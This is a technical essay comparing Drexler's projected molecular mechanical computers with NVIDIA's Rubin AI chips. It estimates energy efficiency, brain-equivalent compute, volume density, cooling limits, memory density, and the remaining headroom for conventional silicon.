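Delivered efficiency can also improve faster than peak efficiency. NVIDIA says Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the Blackwell-based GB200 system on one large language model. Peak FP4 operations per joule have at most about doubled between the two generations, according to figures from Chu and colleagues. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as memory that is almost three times as fast and connections between chips that are twice as fast. NVIDIA's figure is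 a projection for a favourable case, but gains of this kind do not appear in a comparison of peak speeds.

The uncertainty in the mechanical design matters at least as much. If the design's true losses were 50 to 100 times the published figure, it would perform 2 to 3 × 10^14 instructions per joule, and Rubin's FP4 share would rise to about 84 per cent. In the worst case considered earlier, the design would perform 3 × 10^13 instructions per joule, and Rubin would be within a factor of two of it.

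In that worst case, with drag a thousand times higher than Drexler calculated, an interlock would lose about 3 × 10^-20 joules per cycle. A gate in Rubin uses roughly 2,000 times as much, so a mechanical chip built for AI arithmetic would still have a large advantage unless it lost that advantage in moving data.

### Fifteen megawatts of brains

In 1986, Drexler imagined a device that would run a million times faster than a human brain on 15 megawatts. The same power can now run a fairly large group of AI chips, so the two can be compared without counting instructions or gates.

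NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt AI data centre holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or one for every 2,500 watts. At that ratio, 15 megawatts runs 6,000 of them. Their combined peak is 2.1 × 10^20 dense FP4 operations per second, or 2.4 × 10^19 at FP16. Both totals are slightly too high, because NVIDIA multiplies the peak speed of one chip by the number of chips. If every chip drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per chip would be left for ordinary processors, networking and cooling, so most of the chips would probably have to run at a lower power setting and speed.

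Deciding how much computing equals one brain is harder. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. The one he trusts most adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks, and suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second would be enough. Another scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina or part of the visual system. A third uses the Landauer limit to set an upper bound. At body temperature, a brain that uses 15 watts can erase at most about 5 × 10^21 bits per second. The fourth, which he discusses only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts can send one another.

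Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOPs per second is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. He stresses that neuroscientists do not agree on any figure. The table shows how many brains 6,000 Rubin GPUs would equal under each estimate. Drexler's device would equal a million brains.

| FLOPs per second for one brain | Carlsmith's assessment | Brains at FP16 | Brains at FP4 |
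|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | low end of the plausible range | 2.4 million | 21 million |
| 10^15 | probably enough | 24,000 | 210,000 |
| 10^17 | high end of the plausible range | 240 | 2,100 |
| 10^21 | very probably enough | 0.02 | 0.2 |

At the middle estimate of 10^15, silicon supplies about a fifth of what Drexler imagined if 4-bit numbers (FP4) are good enough, and about a fortieth if the work needs 16 bits (FP16). Ho and colleagues note that 4 bits is in line with existing estimates of the precision of the brain's operations, which is a reason to use the FP4 column. At the low estimate, silicon has already passed the target in either format. At the high estimate, it falls short by a factor of about 500 at FP4 and 4,000 at FP16.

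The 1986 device was to use as much energy per operation as a brain, so comparing silicon with the device means comparing it with the brain. A brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOPs per second on 15 watts achieves 6.7 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule. The Rubin data centre achieves 1.4 × 10^13 at FP4, including the energy used by cooling and other equipment. On a logarithmic scale, silicon has covered 90 per cent of the distance from the 1992 processor to the brain's efficiency.

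At the 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule projected for the 1992 design, 15 megawatts would run 2.5 × 10^23 instructions per second. If one instruction is equivalent to one FLOP, that would be enough for 250 million brains at the middle estimate, 250 times as many as Drexler had imagined six years earlier.

These counts assume that the chips have enough memory and can move data fast enough. Carlsmith states this assumption explicitly, but it may not hold. He mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The memory attached to 6,000 Rubin GPUs totals about 1,700 terabytes, a sixth of that requirement. Carlsmith's estimates also cover only hardware. Matching a brain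 would require the right software too, which may be very hard to create.

### The speed of a single train of thought

Drexler described a single mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. It would get through a year of thought in 32 seconds. A million minds thinking at normal speed would perform the same number of operations per second, and they could divide up a year's work if it consisted of separate tasks. But they would save little time on a long argument in which each step depends on the one before.

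Silicon's efficiency comes almost entirely from doing many operations at once. A Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its main memory, enough to read all 288 gigabytes 67 times per second. A language model has to read the weights it uses each time it writes a token. If a model filled the memory of all 6,000 chips and used every weight for every token, it could write at most 67 tokens per second, regardless of how many arithmetic units the chips had.

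Most large models now run faster by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. A model that read a twentieth of the memory for each token could in principle generate about 1,300 tokens per second, before allowing for delays as the chips exchange results. People speak at two or three words per second, so a single stream of text from the machine would be roughly tens to hundreds of times faster than a person. That is still thousands of times short of the factor of a million that Drexler projected.

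To reach 35 petaFLOPS, Rubin has to perform about 1,800 operations for every byte it reads from main memory. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, and each use counts as two operations, so the chip must use each weight about 450 times per fetch. It can do this by processing about 450 tokens together, usually from different users or different parts of a long input. A single stream that generates one token at a time uses each weight once per fetch, so it gets only about 1/450 of the chip's peak speed. The 210,000 brains in the table are therefore available only when many run at once.

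Distance would still be a problem with a faster chip. Nerve cells take about a millisecond to fire, so a mind running a million times faster would have to complete the same step in a nanosecond. In that time, Rubin's clock ticks two or three times and light travels 30 centimetres. The 6,000 chips would fill 83 racks, and even at the speed of light, a signal would take 100 nanoseconds, or a hundred of these steps, to cross a 30-metre room.

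Drexler's device would have been the size of a coffee mug, which reduces the distance problem for mechanical signals but does not remove it. At the speed of sound in diamond, a mechanical signal would take 10 microseconds to cross a 10-centimetre mug, or 10,000 of the fast mind's steps. A device that kept the brain's pattern of long connections would have to use electricity or light for them. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and a million times that is about a third of the speed of light.

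The mechanical design's gates would also be slow for this purpose. The benchmark processor completes one instruction per nanosecond, so it could carry out only one instruction in each step of the fast mind. The device would therefore need an enormous number of processors, each handling a tiny part of the brain. Freitas expects mechanical switches to take at least about 50 picoseconds and thinks electronic ones could be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

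## Computing per unit of volume and mass

In the mechanical design, an interlock takes up about 16 cubic nanometres and a register about 40. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 8 square centimetres of silicon, or 10,000 square nanometres per transistor. Rubin has 336 billion on two pieces of silicon, each about that size, so each transistor has roughly 5,000 square nanometres. About 750 interlocks would fit side by side in that area. The whole benchmark processor, a cube 400 nanometres wide, would cover as much of Rubin's silicon as 34 transistors, enough for about seven simple logic gates.

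Comparing areas understates the difference, because interlocks can fill a solid block while a chip's transistors lie in a single layer. The transistors and their wires occupy about the top 10 micrometres of the chip. The rest of its thickness, nearly 0.8 millimetres, is plain silicon that gives it strength.

A working chip also needs a package, a cooling plate and a power supply. At 2,300 watts and about 0.7 volts, NVIDIA's Rubin GPU draws more than 3,000 amperes, so it needs thick copper conductors and voltage converters close by. Gigabyte's version of the NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in 18 computing trays, each one rack unit high. Its four power shelves take up another 12 units.

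That rack is 1.2 metres deep, 0.6 metres wide and 2.3 metres tall, a volume of 1.66 cubic metres. NVIDIA says it weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms) and contains 1.3 million components and more than two miles of copper cable. The silicon of the 72 GPUs makes up about 1/19,000 of the rack's volume and 1/9,000 of its weight.

| Part | Volume (cubic nanometres) |
|---|---|
| Interlock | 16 |
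| Register | 40 |
| Interlock with its share of the benchmark processor | 64 |
| Rubin transistor with the wiring above it | 5 × 10^7 |
| Rubin transistor with the full thickness of silicon | 4 × 10^9 |
| GPU or CPU transistor with its share of the rack | 5 × 10^13 |

The last volume is a cube 37 micrometres wide. It would hold about 800,000 benchmark processors.

### The gaps in orders of magnitude

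Rubin's two main pieces of silicon have a volume of about 1.2 cubic centimetres and weigh about 3 grams. They perform 3.5 × 10^16 dense FP4 operations per second, and the whole rack performs 2.52 × 10^18. The table compares both with the benchmark processor on its own and with the one-centimetre block of about 10^12 processors that Drexler expected to be able to cool. The table assumes that the block, with its coolant, is about as dense as water. An operation is one instruction for the mechanical machines and one FP4 operation for Rubin.

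| Machine | Operations per second per cm³ | Operations per second per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark processor alone (calculated) | 1.6 × 10^22 | 10^25 |
| Cooled block of processors (calculated) | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Rubin, bare silicon | 2.8 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Rubin, complete rack | 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^15 |

| Gap in orders of magnitude | By volume | By mass |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark processor and bare silicon | 5.8 | 5.9 |
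| Benchmark processor and rack | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Cooled block and bare silicon | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Cooled block and rack | 8.8 | 8.9 |

At FP16, every gap is 0.9 orders of magnitude wider. Counting gate operations widens the gaps by about three more orders of magnitude, as it did for energy. By that count, the benchmark processor does 500 million times as much work per cubic centimetre as Rubin's bare silicon.

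The fairest comparison depends on the size of the machine. A medical robot a few micrometres wide could use a single benchmark processor but not a rack, so the first row is the relevant one. For a machine that does the work of a data centre, the last row is fairer because both figures include cooling. That row still unfairly favours the mechanical block, whose volume excludes main memory, the power supply and the equipment that would chill its coolant.

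Silicon nevertheless does far more computing per unit of volume than it did in 1992. A 486 had about a square centimetre of silicon, which gives it roughly 7 × 10^8 instructions per second per cubic centimetre. Rubin's bare silicon improves on that by 7.6 orders of magnitude. The projected improvement was 12.1 orders for the cooled block and 13.4 for the processor alone, so silicon has achieved 57 to 63 per cent of the projected orders of magnitude. That is slightly less than the 67 per cent for FP4 operations per joule.

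### Heat as the link between density and efficiency

Nearly all the power a computer uses turns into heat inside it. The rate of computing in a given volume is therefore

operations per second per cm³ = operations per joule × watts per cm³.

A designer can increase computing per unit of volume by using less energy per operation or by removing more heat from each cubic centimetre. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes its cooling equipment for a rack heat output of about 227 kilowatts. The rack occupies 1.66 cubic metres, so it gives off 0.14 watts per cubic centimetre. The cooled mechanical block would give off 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre.

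Of the 8.8 orders of magnitude between the block and the rack, only 3.0 come from better energy efficiency. The other 5.9 come from packing more heat into the same space. Most of the projected density advantage therefore depends on Drexler's cooling system and on the willingness to use it. Data centres have little reason to pack heat that densely, because floor space costs less than chips or electricity.

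Packing a computer tightly still has a benefit, because signals cannot outrun light and take less time to cross a smaller machine. *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game* (DeBenedictis, 2004), a study for Sandia National Laboratories of the physical limits of supercomputers, weighs this benefit against cooling. Heat has to leave through the surface, so a larger machine is easier to cool, and the best size is the smallest one the cooling system can handle. If a design gives off too much heat, DeBenedictis "inflates" it by moving all its parts evenly apart until the surface is large enough.

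### The cooling Drexler assumed

A single benchmark processor needs no cooling system. It gives off 60 nanowatts, which would raise its temperature by about 0.03°C in still water. Cooling becomes a problem when many processors are packed together, because each gives off about a million watts per cubic centimetre of its own volume.

Conduction alone could not cool a solid block of them. In a slab of thickness L that gives off q watts per cubic metre and loses heat from both faces, the middle is hotter than the faces by

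ΔT = qL²/8k,

where k is the thermal conductivity of the material. Freitas gives about 2,000 watts per metre per kelvin for diamond at room temperature, one of the highest values of any material. A slab of packed processors one millimetre thick, if it conducted as well as solid diamond, would be about 60°C hotter in the middle. At one centimetre the formula gives nearly 6,000°C, so the block would destroy itself long before it reached a steady temperature.

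Drexler's solution was to run coolant through the block in branching pipes, known as fractal plumbing. The cooling section of *Nanosystems* covers Murray's law, a rule for blood vessels. When a vessel splits, the cubes of the branches' widths add up to the cube of the original width, so two equal branches are each 79 per cent as wide as the original. These proportions limit the pumping work for a given volume of fluid.

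The coolant would contain capsules of ice, less than a micrometre wide, in a light hydrocarbon that stays liquid in the cold. According to Freitas, melting ice absorbs 306 joules per cubic centimetre. Water that warms by 10°C absorbs only 42. Boiling water absorbs 2,170, but the steam takes up more than a thousand times as much space, which makes it hard to remove from a small machine.

Drexler's list of capabilities includes a cooling system that removes about 100,000 watts from one cubic centimetre. Later accounts disagree about the figure. DeBenedictis gives 10,000 watts for a one-centimetre cube in the text and 100,000 watts per square centimetre in the tables. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2010) describes a trillion computers in a cubic centimetre giving off 10,000 watts, although at 60 nanowatts each they would give off 60,000. A slide on *Entropy transport (cooling)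 technologies* gives 10,000 watts per square centimetre, which may explain the confusion, because 60,000 watts from a one-centimetre cube is 10,000 watts through each of its six faces.

If the true limit were 10,000 watts for the whole cube, the cooled block would perform 10^20 instructions per second instead of 10^21. That would narrow its lead over bare silicon from 4.6 orders of magnitude to 3.6.

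Removing 100,000 watts would require about 650 cubic centimetres of coolant to pass through the block every second, if half of the fluid is ice. With half of the cube's surface open to incoming fluid, the coolant would enter at about 2 metres per second. Freitas describes coolant flowing at near the speed of sound, but a one-centimetre block would not need that speed in its main pipes.

Getting the heat into the coolant also looks manageable. If the finest channels were flat and 20 micrometres apart, a cubic centimetre would contain about 1,000 square centimetres of channel wall. Each square centimetre would have to pass only 100 watts, about the same as the surface of a modern chip. The harder problem, as DeBenedictis notes, is to pump the fluid fast enough without bursting the small pipes. The melted ice also has to be refrozen outside the machine. Even a perfect refrigerator that releases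 its heat at 45°C uses about one watt of power for every six watts of heat it removes.

By 1993, other designs had adopted the figure of 10^21 instructions per second per cubic centimetre. *Utility Fog*, Hall's proposal for a material made of robots a tenth of a millimetre wide, assumed controllers that perform 1,000 MIPS per cubic micrometre, which is the same density. Drexler was more careful about larger volumes. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy*, he gives the power density of his tiny motors as more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre, but adds that cooling would presumably rule out running a solid cubic metre of them.

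The power density possible in a small processor may also be impossible in a larger one. If the heat a block can lose grows with its surface, a cube ten centimetres wide could lose 10 megawatts, or 10,000 watts per cubic centimetre, a tenth of the density allowed in a one-centimetre cube. The coffee-mug device of 1986 would exceed this limit. It was to draw 15 megawatts, but a mug 8 centimetres wide and 10 tall has about 350 square centimetres of surface, enough to lose about 6 megawatts by Drexler's later figure.

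A mechanical computer with the volume of a Rubin rack could dissipate about 1.4 gigawatts, the output of a large power station. It would perform 8 × 10^18 instructions per second per cubic centimetre, 6.7 orders of magnitude more than the rack instead of 8.8. A mechanical computer limited to the rack's 227 kilowatts would be a cube about 1.5 centimetres wide and would still perform 900 times as many operations per second as the rack.

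If the true friction losses were 50 to 100 times Drexler's figure, the benchmark processor would still be a cube 400 nanometres wide, but a one-centimetre block could run only a fiftieth to a hundredth as many processors before it overheated. The block would then perform 1 to 2 × 10^19 instructions per second, giving it roughly 350 to 700 times the computing density of Rubin's bare silicon.

### The cooling that exists

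In 2004 DeBenedictis listed heat removal of about 100 watts per square centimetre for ordinary heat sinks, for sprays of evaporating liquid and for fine channels of water. *Advances in High Performance Cooling for Electronics* (Electronics Cooling, 2005) explains why removing that much heat was already hard. If the chip is 50°C hotter than its coolant, each square metre has to transfer 20,000 watts per degree of difference, and air conducts heat too poorly to do this without a much larger surface.

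Rubin gives off about 140 watts per square centimetre of silicon and is available only with liquid cooling. According to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, water enters the rack at about 45°C, flows through metal plates pressed against the chips and leaves at 55 to 65°C. Removing the rack's 227 kilowatts of heat takes roughly 3 to 5 litres of water per second. In many climates, data centres can cool the water back to 45°C without refrigeration.

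Laboratory systems have removed far more heat per unit area than commercial ones. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford University removed 790 watts per square centimetre by running water through narrow channels etched into the silicon. The cooled mechanical block would lose about 17,000 watts per square centimetre of its outer surface, roughly 20 times their result and 120 times what Rubin's cooling handles.

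The two figures are not quite comparable, because the laboratory figure describes heat passing from silicon into water, while Drexler's describes heat leaving a whole block in pipes. Carrying heat away in a pipe is easier than transferring it from silicon to water. By DeBenedictis's figures, water moving at one metre per second and warming by 15°C carries about 6,300 watts per square centimetre of the pipe's cross-section. Nobody has shown that a solid block of working circuits can transfer its heat to the coolant at close to the rate Drexler assumed.

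### Stacking silicon

The obvious way to pack silicon more densely is to stack chips. A chip ground down to 0.05 millimetres thick still works, so 200 layers could fit in a centimetre. At Rubin's 140 watts per square centimetre, a one-centimetre cube with every layer running would give off about 29,000 watts. If each of its six faces lost heat as fast as Rubin's cooling plates allow, the cube could shed about 860 watts, enough to run only about six of the 200 layers at once.

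FrostyTech's *IBM Cools 3-D Processors with H2O* describes a prototype that IBM built with the Fraunhofer Institute in Berlin, which cools a stack of chips by running water directly between them. If each layer of silicon and its water channel were together 0.2 millimetres thick, a cubic centimetre would hold 50 layers and give off about 7,000 watts. It would perform about 10^17 FP4 operations per second, four times as many as today's bare silicon performs per cubic centimetre.

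The stack also needs power. At 0.7 volts, 7,000 watts requires 10,000 amperes, and the conductors would take up space needed for coolant. Scientific American describes an attempt by Bruno Michel and colleagues at IBM to deliver power in a liquid. They pump a solution of vanadium ions through channels 100 to 200 micrometres wide, where a chemical reaction produces electricity next to the chip.

If engineers solved all of these problems and cooled the stack as well as Drexler's block, at 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre, each cubic centimetre would perform 1.5 × 10^18 FP4 operations per second at Rubin's efficiency, 54 times as many as today's bare silicon. The mechanical block would still perform about 660 times as many as the stack, because it performs that many times more operations per joule.

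At its present efficiency, silicon would have to give off 66 megawatts per cubic centimetre to match the block, and a gigawatt to match a single benchmark processor. Better stacking can therefore close only part of the gap, and the rest depends on using less energy per operation.

Manufacturers have so far stacked logic only a little. AMD's MI300 chips, on sale since 2023, have computing dies on top of a second layer that holds cache memory and connections. Rubin's two main dies lie side by side.

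### Stored bits per unit of volume

Memory is easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment and give off little heat. Rubin's 288 gigabytes of fast memory (HBM4) come in eight stacks of 36 gigabytes each. Converge Digest's *Dell Unveils Vera Rubin Rack Supporting 144 GPUs* lists the stacks as 12 or 16 layers high. Each stack takes up roughly a tenth of a cubic centimetre, so it stores about 3 bits per cubic micrometre.

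Flash memory, which is slower and wears out, is much denser. Its makers build hundreds of layers of cells on one piece of silicon and store several bits in each cell. The densest designs hold roughly 30 billion bits per square millimetre. In a chip 40 micrometres thick, that is about 750 bits per cubic micrometre.

| Memory | Bits per cubic micrometre |
|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 3 |
| Flash chip | 750 |
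| Mechanical registers (calculated) | 10^7 |
| DNA | 10^9 |
| Molecular tape (calculated) | 10^10 |
| Missing atoms in diamond (theoretical) | 2 × 10^11 |

The mechanical registers would be 6.5 orders of magnitude denser than HBM4 and 4.1 orders denser than flash. If built from these registers, all of Rubin's fast memory would fit in a cube about 60 micrometres wide, roughly the thickness of a human hair.

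Projections of memory density are easier to believe than those of processor speed, because DNA already stores information a hundred times more densely than the mechanical registers would. But DNA storage has no fast moving parts, and reading it is slow. Freitas projects that a register memory would deliver about 10^10 bits per second and a tape 10^9. One HBM4 stack delivers about 2 × 10^13, so a mechanical memory would need thousands of separately readable sections to match it.

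A megabyte of registers takes up 12 times as much room as its processor, but this matters less than it seems in a one-centimetre block because the memory can go in the space that cooling leaves between the processors. A trillion processors with a megabyte each would fill 86 per cent of the cube. If the coolant pipes need half the cube, the block would have room for only about 580 billion processors and would perform about 6 × 10^20 instructions per second.

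## How much further conventional silicon can go

Silicon can match the mechanical design only if each operation uses much less energy, however densely engineers pack the chips and however well they cool them. In 2023 Ho and colleagues published a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule for the highest efficiency an ordinary chip could reach, about 200 times their figure for the H100.

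They define an ordinary chip as one that computes digitally, stores bits as electric charge, keeps its memory separate from its logic and turns the energy of each signal into heat. This definition excludes analogue circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and circuits that recover their energy.

### The five inputs

The estimate adds the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

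E = N × (Q + C × L × V²).

E is the energy of one 4-bit operation, and N is the number of transistors that switch to produce it. Q is the energy each transistor loses when it switches. C is the wire capacitance per unit length, L is the length of wire each switch must charge, and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues use CV² instead of ½CV² to count both charging and discharging the wire.

| Input | Today | Range at the limit | Middle of the range |
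|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (Q) | 30 to 50 aJ | 0.03 to 1 aJ | 0.17 aJ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 2,300 (Rubin) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre (C) | 2 pF | 0.2 to 2 pF | 0.6 pF |
| Wire per switch (L) | 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

An attojoule (aJ) is 10^-18 joules, or about 240 kT. The middle of each range is its geometric mean, which lies the same factor away from both ends.

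### Transistors

Ho and colleagues estimate the energy of a switch at 0.03 to 1 attojoules, or 7 to 240 kT. They start from the Landauer limit, multiply it by 10 to 100 for reliability, and then widen the range to cover earlier studies.

The bottom of that range, 7 kT, is too low for ordinary logic because a transistor switching with that much energy would fail about once in 1,400 operations. Frank (2005), in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, puts the practical minimum at about 40 kT, which allows roughly one error in 10^17 operations. The middle of the range, 42 kT, is close to that minimum. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* uses 100 kT, but notes that neural networks tolerate some errors and could run on less.

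Present transistors use far more energy than any of these figures. In the same article's simulations, one switch of a state-of-the-art transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules, or 7,000 to 12,000 kT. Its gate has a capacitance of 64 attofarads and holds about 280 electrons at 0.7 volts. Frank doubts that field-effect transistors, the type in all CMOS chips, can work with many fewer than 100 electrons. At the middle values in the table, a transistor would have to work with about four electrons. The central estimate therefore depends on a thermodynamic argument about what is possible, and nobody knows how to build a transistor that would reach it.

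The low estimate for transistor switches per operation is 30, for a 4-bit multiplier alone. For the high estimate, Ho and colleagues multiply that circuit's 300 transistors by ten to allow for control circuits, and assume that nearly all of the resulting 3,000 switch. Rubin has about 23,000 transistors for each FP4 operation it completes per cycle. If one in ten of them switches, that is about 2,300 switches per operation, near the top of the range.

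### Wires

Wire capacitance per centimetre has barely fallen since at least 2007. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the engineering association IEEE publishes for the chip industry, forecast no fall in the next 15 years.

Thinner wires have slightly less capacitance but much more resistance, so signals travel more slowly. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) reports that the resistance of copper wires is already rising exponentially as they shrink. A better insulator between the wires could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four, because silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1. Many of the better insulators are too brittle to survive manufacturing. Engineers could instead move the wires farther apart, but that would make the chip larger and the wires longer. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold reduction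 in their most optimistic case.

The length of wire charged per switch can be estimated from the H100's power. If a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, and all 700 watts go into charging wires to 1 volt, each switch charges 240 nanometres of wire. That is five times the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, which was 48 nanometres on the most advanced process of the time. At 0.7 volts, the same calculation gives 490 nanometres. But transistors may account for up to half of a chip's energy, and subtracting that half brings the length back to about 240 nanometres.

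For future chips, Ho and colleagues assume that wires will remain five times as long as the gate pitch. The 2022 roadmap projects a pitch of 38 nanometres by 2037, so wires would be 190 nanometres long. For their lower estimate, Ho and colleagues take the 0.5 nanometres at which silicon's crystal pattern repeats as the narrowest possible gate, then multiply by five for the whole transistor and by five again for the wire, which gives 12.5 nanometres. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* sets a similar limit, with miniaturisation stopping at or before 0.7 nanometres.

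Industry plans are much closer to the upper end. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian chip research centre, keeps the gate pitch at 42 nanometres for several generations and relies on vertical integration to increase density further. Five times that pitch is 210 nanometres, slightly outside the range. But stacking could shorten the wires without shrinking the transistors, and a rule based on gate pitch would not account for that.

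### The minimum voltage

Voltage affects the wire losses more than the other two wire inputs do, because the energy depends on its square. Going from 0.6 volts to 0.1 volts saves a factor of 36. The theoretical minimum for a working CMOS gate is

V_min = 2(kT/e) × ln(1 + S/(ln 10 × kT/e)),

where e is the charge of an electron and S is the voltage step that changes a transistor's current tenfold, ideally 60 millivolts. At room temperature kT/e is 26 millivolts, so the minimum is 36 millivolts. (Ho and colleagues print the formula without its first logarithm, which would give 104 millivolts, but they use the correct value of 36.)

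At 36 millivolts, a transistor passes only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off. A large circuit at that voltage would need so much error correction that the correction would probably use all the energy the low voltage saved.

A circuit uses the least energy at a voltage above the theoretical minimum. Near and below the threshold voltage, it slows down exponentially as the voltage falls, so it leaks for longer during each operation. Studies that Ho and colleagues cite found the lowest total energy at around 0.2 volts, for example in a 16-bit multiplier. According to another study, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. The range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts covers both estimates, and its upper end is the roadmap's forecast for 2037.

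Chip makers are beginning to enter this range. Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that 2-nanometre transistors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC perform especially well below 0.6 volts. But *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* argues that running a chip at an acceptable speed on less than 0.3 volts will require a "revolutionary new transistor".

Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the total. They estimate that a future transistor would leak at most 3 × 10^-16 watts, or 24 microwatts for a chip with 80 billion of them, which is negligible in most of their cases. But very low leakage is hard to combine with very low voltage. At 0.1 volts, even an ideal transistor passes only about 46 times as much current when on as when off, so a transistor with very low leakage would also carry very little current when on, and the chip would run very slowly.

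### The result and its end points

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges by repeatedly drawing a random value for each input, treating every tenfold step within a range as equally likely. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of the results should therefore lie within a factor of five of the mean, between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16.

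The paper's table misprints both ends of the range for wires. With every input at its most favourable value, wires alone would allow 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule, but the table gives 1.3 × 10^18. The paper's text uses the correct figure of about 10^19. At the unfavourable end, the stated inputs give 2.4 × 10^13, but the table gives 1.5 × 10^13.

These slips do not seem to have affected the result. A rough recalculation that treats the stated inputs as independent gives 5 to 7 × 10^15. Allowing for correlations between them, as Ho and colleagues do, lowers this range slightly.

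The corrected upper estimate is physically impossible. A wire 12.5 nanometres long with a tenth of today's capacitance would hold about a sixth of an electron at 0.1 volts and lose 0.6 kT each time it switched, which is less than the Landauer limit. Transistor losses also limit the combined maximum to about 10^18.

### Headroom for the chips of 2026

The paper's estimate of a 207-fold remaining gain depends on a conversion between number formats. Because the H100 cannot compute in FP4, Ho and colleagues used the square rule to convert their FP4 ceiling to FP16, dividing it by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. By the same rule, a chip as good as the H100 would perform 2.3 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule, but Rubin, which is four years newer, performs only 1.5 × 10^13.

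| Chip and format | Operations per joule | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 210 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170 |
| MI455X, FP16 | 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 120 to 200 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310 |
| MI455X, FP4 | 1.2 to 2.0 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240 to 390 |

Rubin therefore has a headroom of 170 at FP16 and 310 at FP4. The two differ because its FP4 speed is only 8.75 times its FP16 speed at the same maximum power. The ratio for AMD's MI455X is about 8. Both fall between the 4 expected for moving data and the 16 expected for multiplying. If future chips keep Rubin's ratio of FP4 to FP16 speed, the FP16 ceiling rises to 5.4 × 10^14 and the headroom is 310 in both formats.

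Meta's MTIA is more efficient than Rubin at 16-bit operations. Epoch AI listed it in October 2024 at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule, which leaves a factor of 140.

The FP4 headroom of 310 is the product of two factors. Rubin switches about 2,300 transistors per operation and loses 29 attojoules on each, including losses in the wires. At the ceiling, an operation would take 300 switches, each losing about 0.7 attojoules. Better transistors, shorter wires and lower voltages would have to cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 40, and leaner circuits would have to cut the number of switches by a factor of about 8.

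If transistors need 100 electrons, much of this room for improvement disappears. Switching 100 electrons at 0.24 volts loses 3.9 attojoules in the transistor alone. With the other inputs at their middle values, the ceiling would fall to about 8 × 10^14 FP4 operations per joule, 50 times Rubin's efficiency.

Main memory could also keep a chip from reaching the ceiling, because the estimate covers only the wires within the arithmetic unit. Reading a 4-bit weight from DRAM takes about 20 picojoules. At its peak speed, Rubin uses each weight 450 times per fetch, for 900 operations, so the read takes 2.2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. That is a third of Rubin's total energy per operation but 100 times the total at the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, a chip would need memory at least 100 times as efficient or would have to use each weight at least 47,000 times per fetch.

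Delivered efficiency has further to rise than peak efficiency does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts large AI services on Blackwell and Rubin at 10^12 to 10^13 operations per joule, counting the energy used by memory and the network between chips. Better software and memory could close some of the gap between delivered and peak efficiency without any change to the transistors.

### The ceiling and the mechanical projection

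Drexler's benchmark processor would perform 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule, only 3.5 times silicon's estimated ceiling for FP4 operations. That difference is well within the uncertainty of 0.7 orders of magnitude, which, taken at face value, implies about a one-in-five chance that silicon's FP4 ceiling is higher than the mechanical figure for instructions.

| Machine and result | Switching events per result | Joules per event | Joules per result |
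|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical benchmark, one instruction | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^-23 | 6 × 10^-17 |
| Silicon at its ceiling, one FP4 operation | 300 | 7 × 10^-19 | 2.1 × 10^-16 |

At its efficiency ceiling, silicon running AI models could perform nearly as many 4-bit multiplications per joule as Drexler projected steps per joule for a general-purpose processor. But each processor step involves thousands of times as many switching events as a 4-bit multiplication. An ideal silicon transistor, with its wire, would still use about 12,000 times as much energy per switching event as a mechanical interlock.

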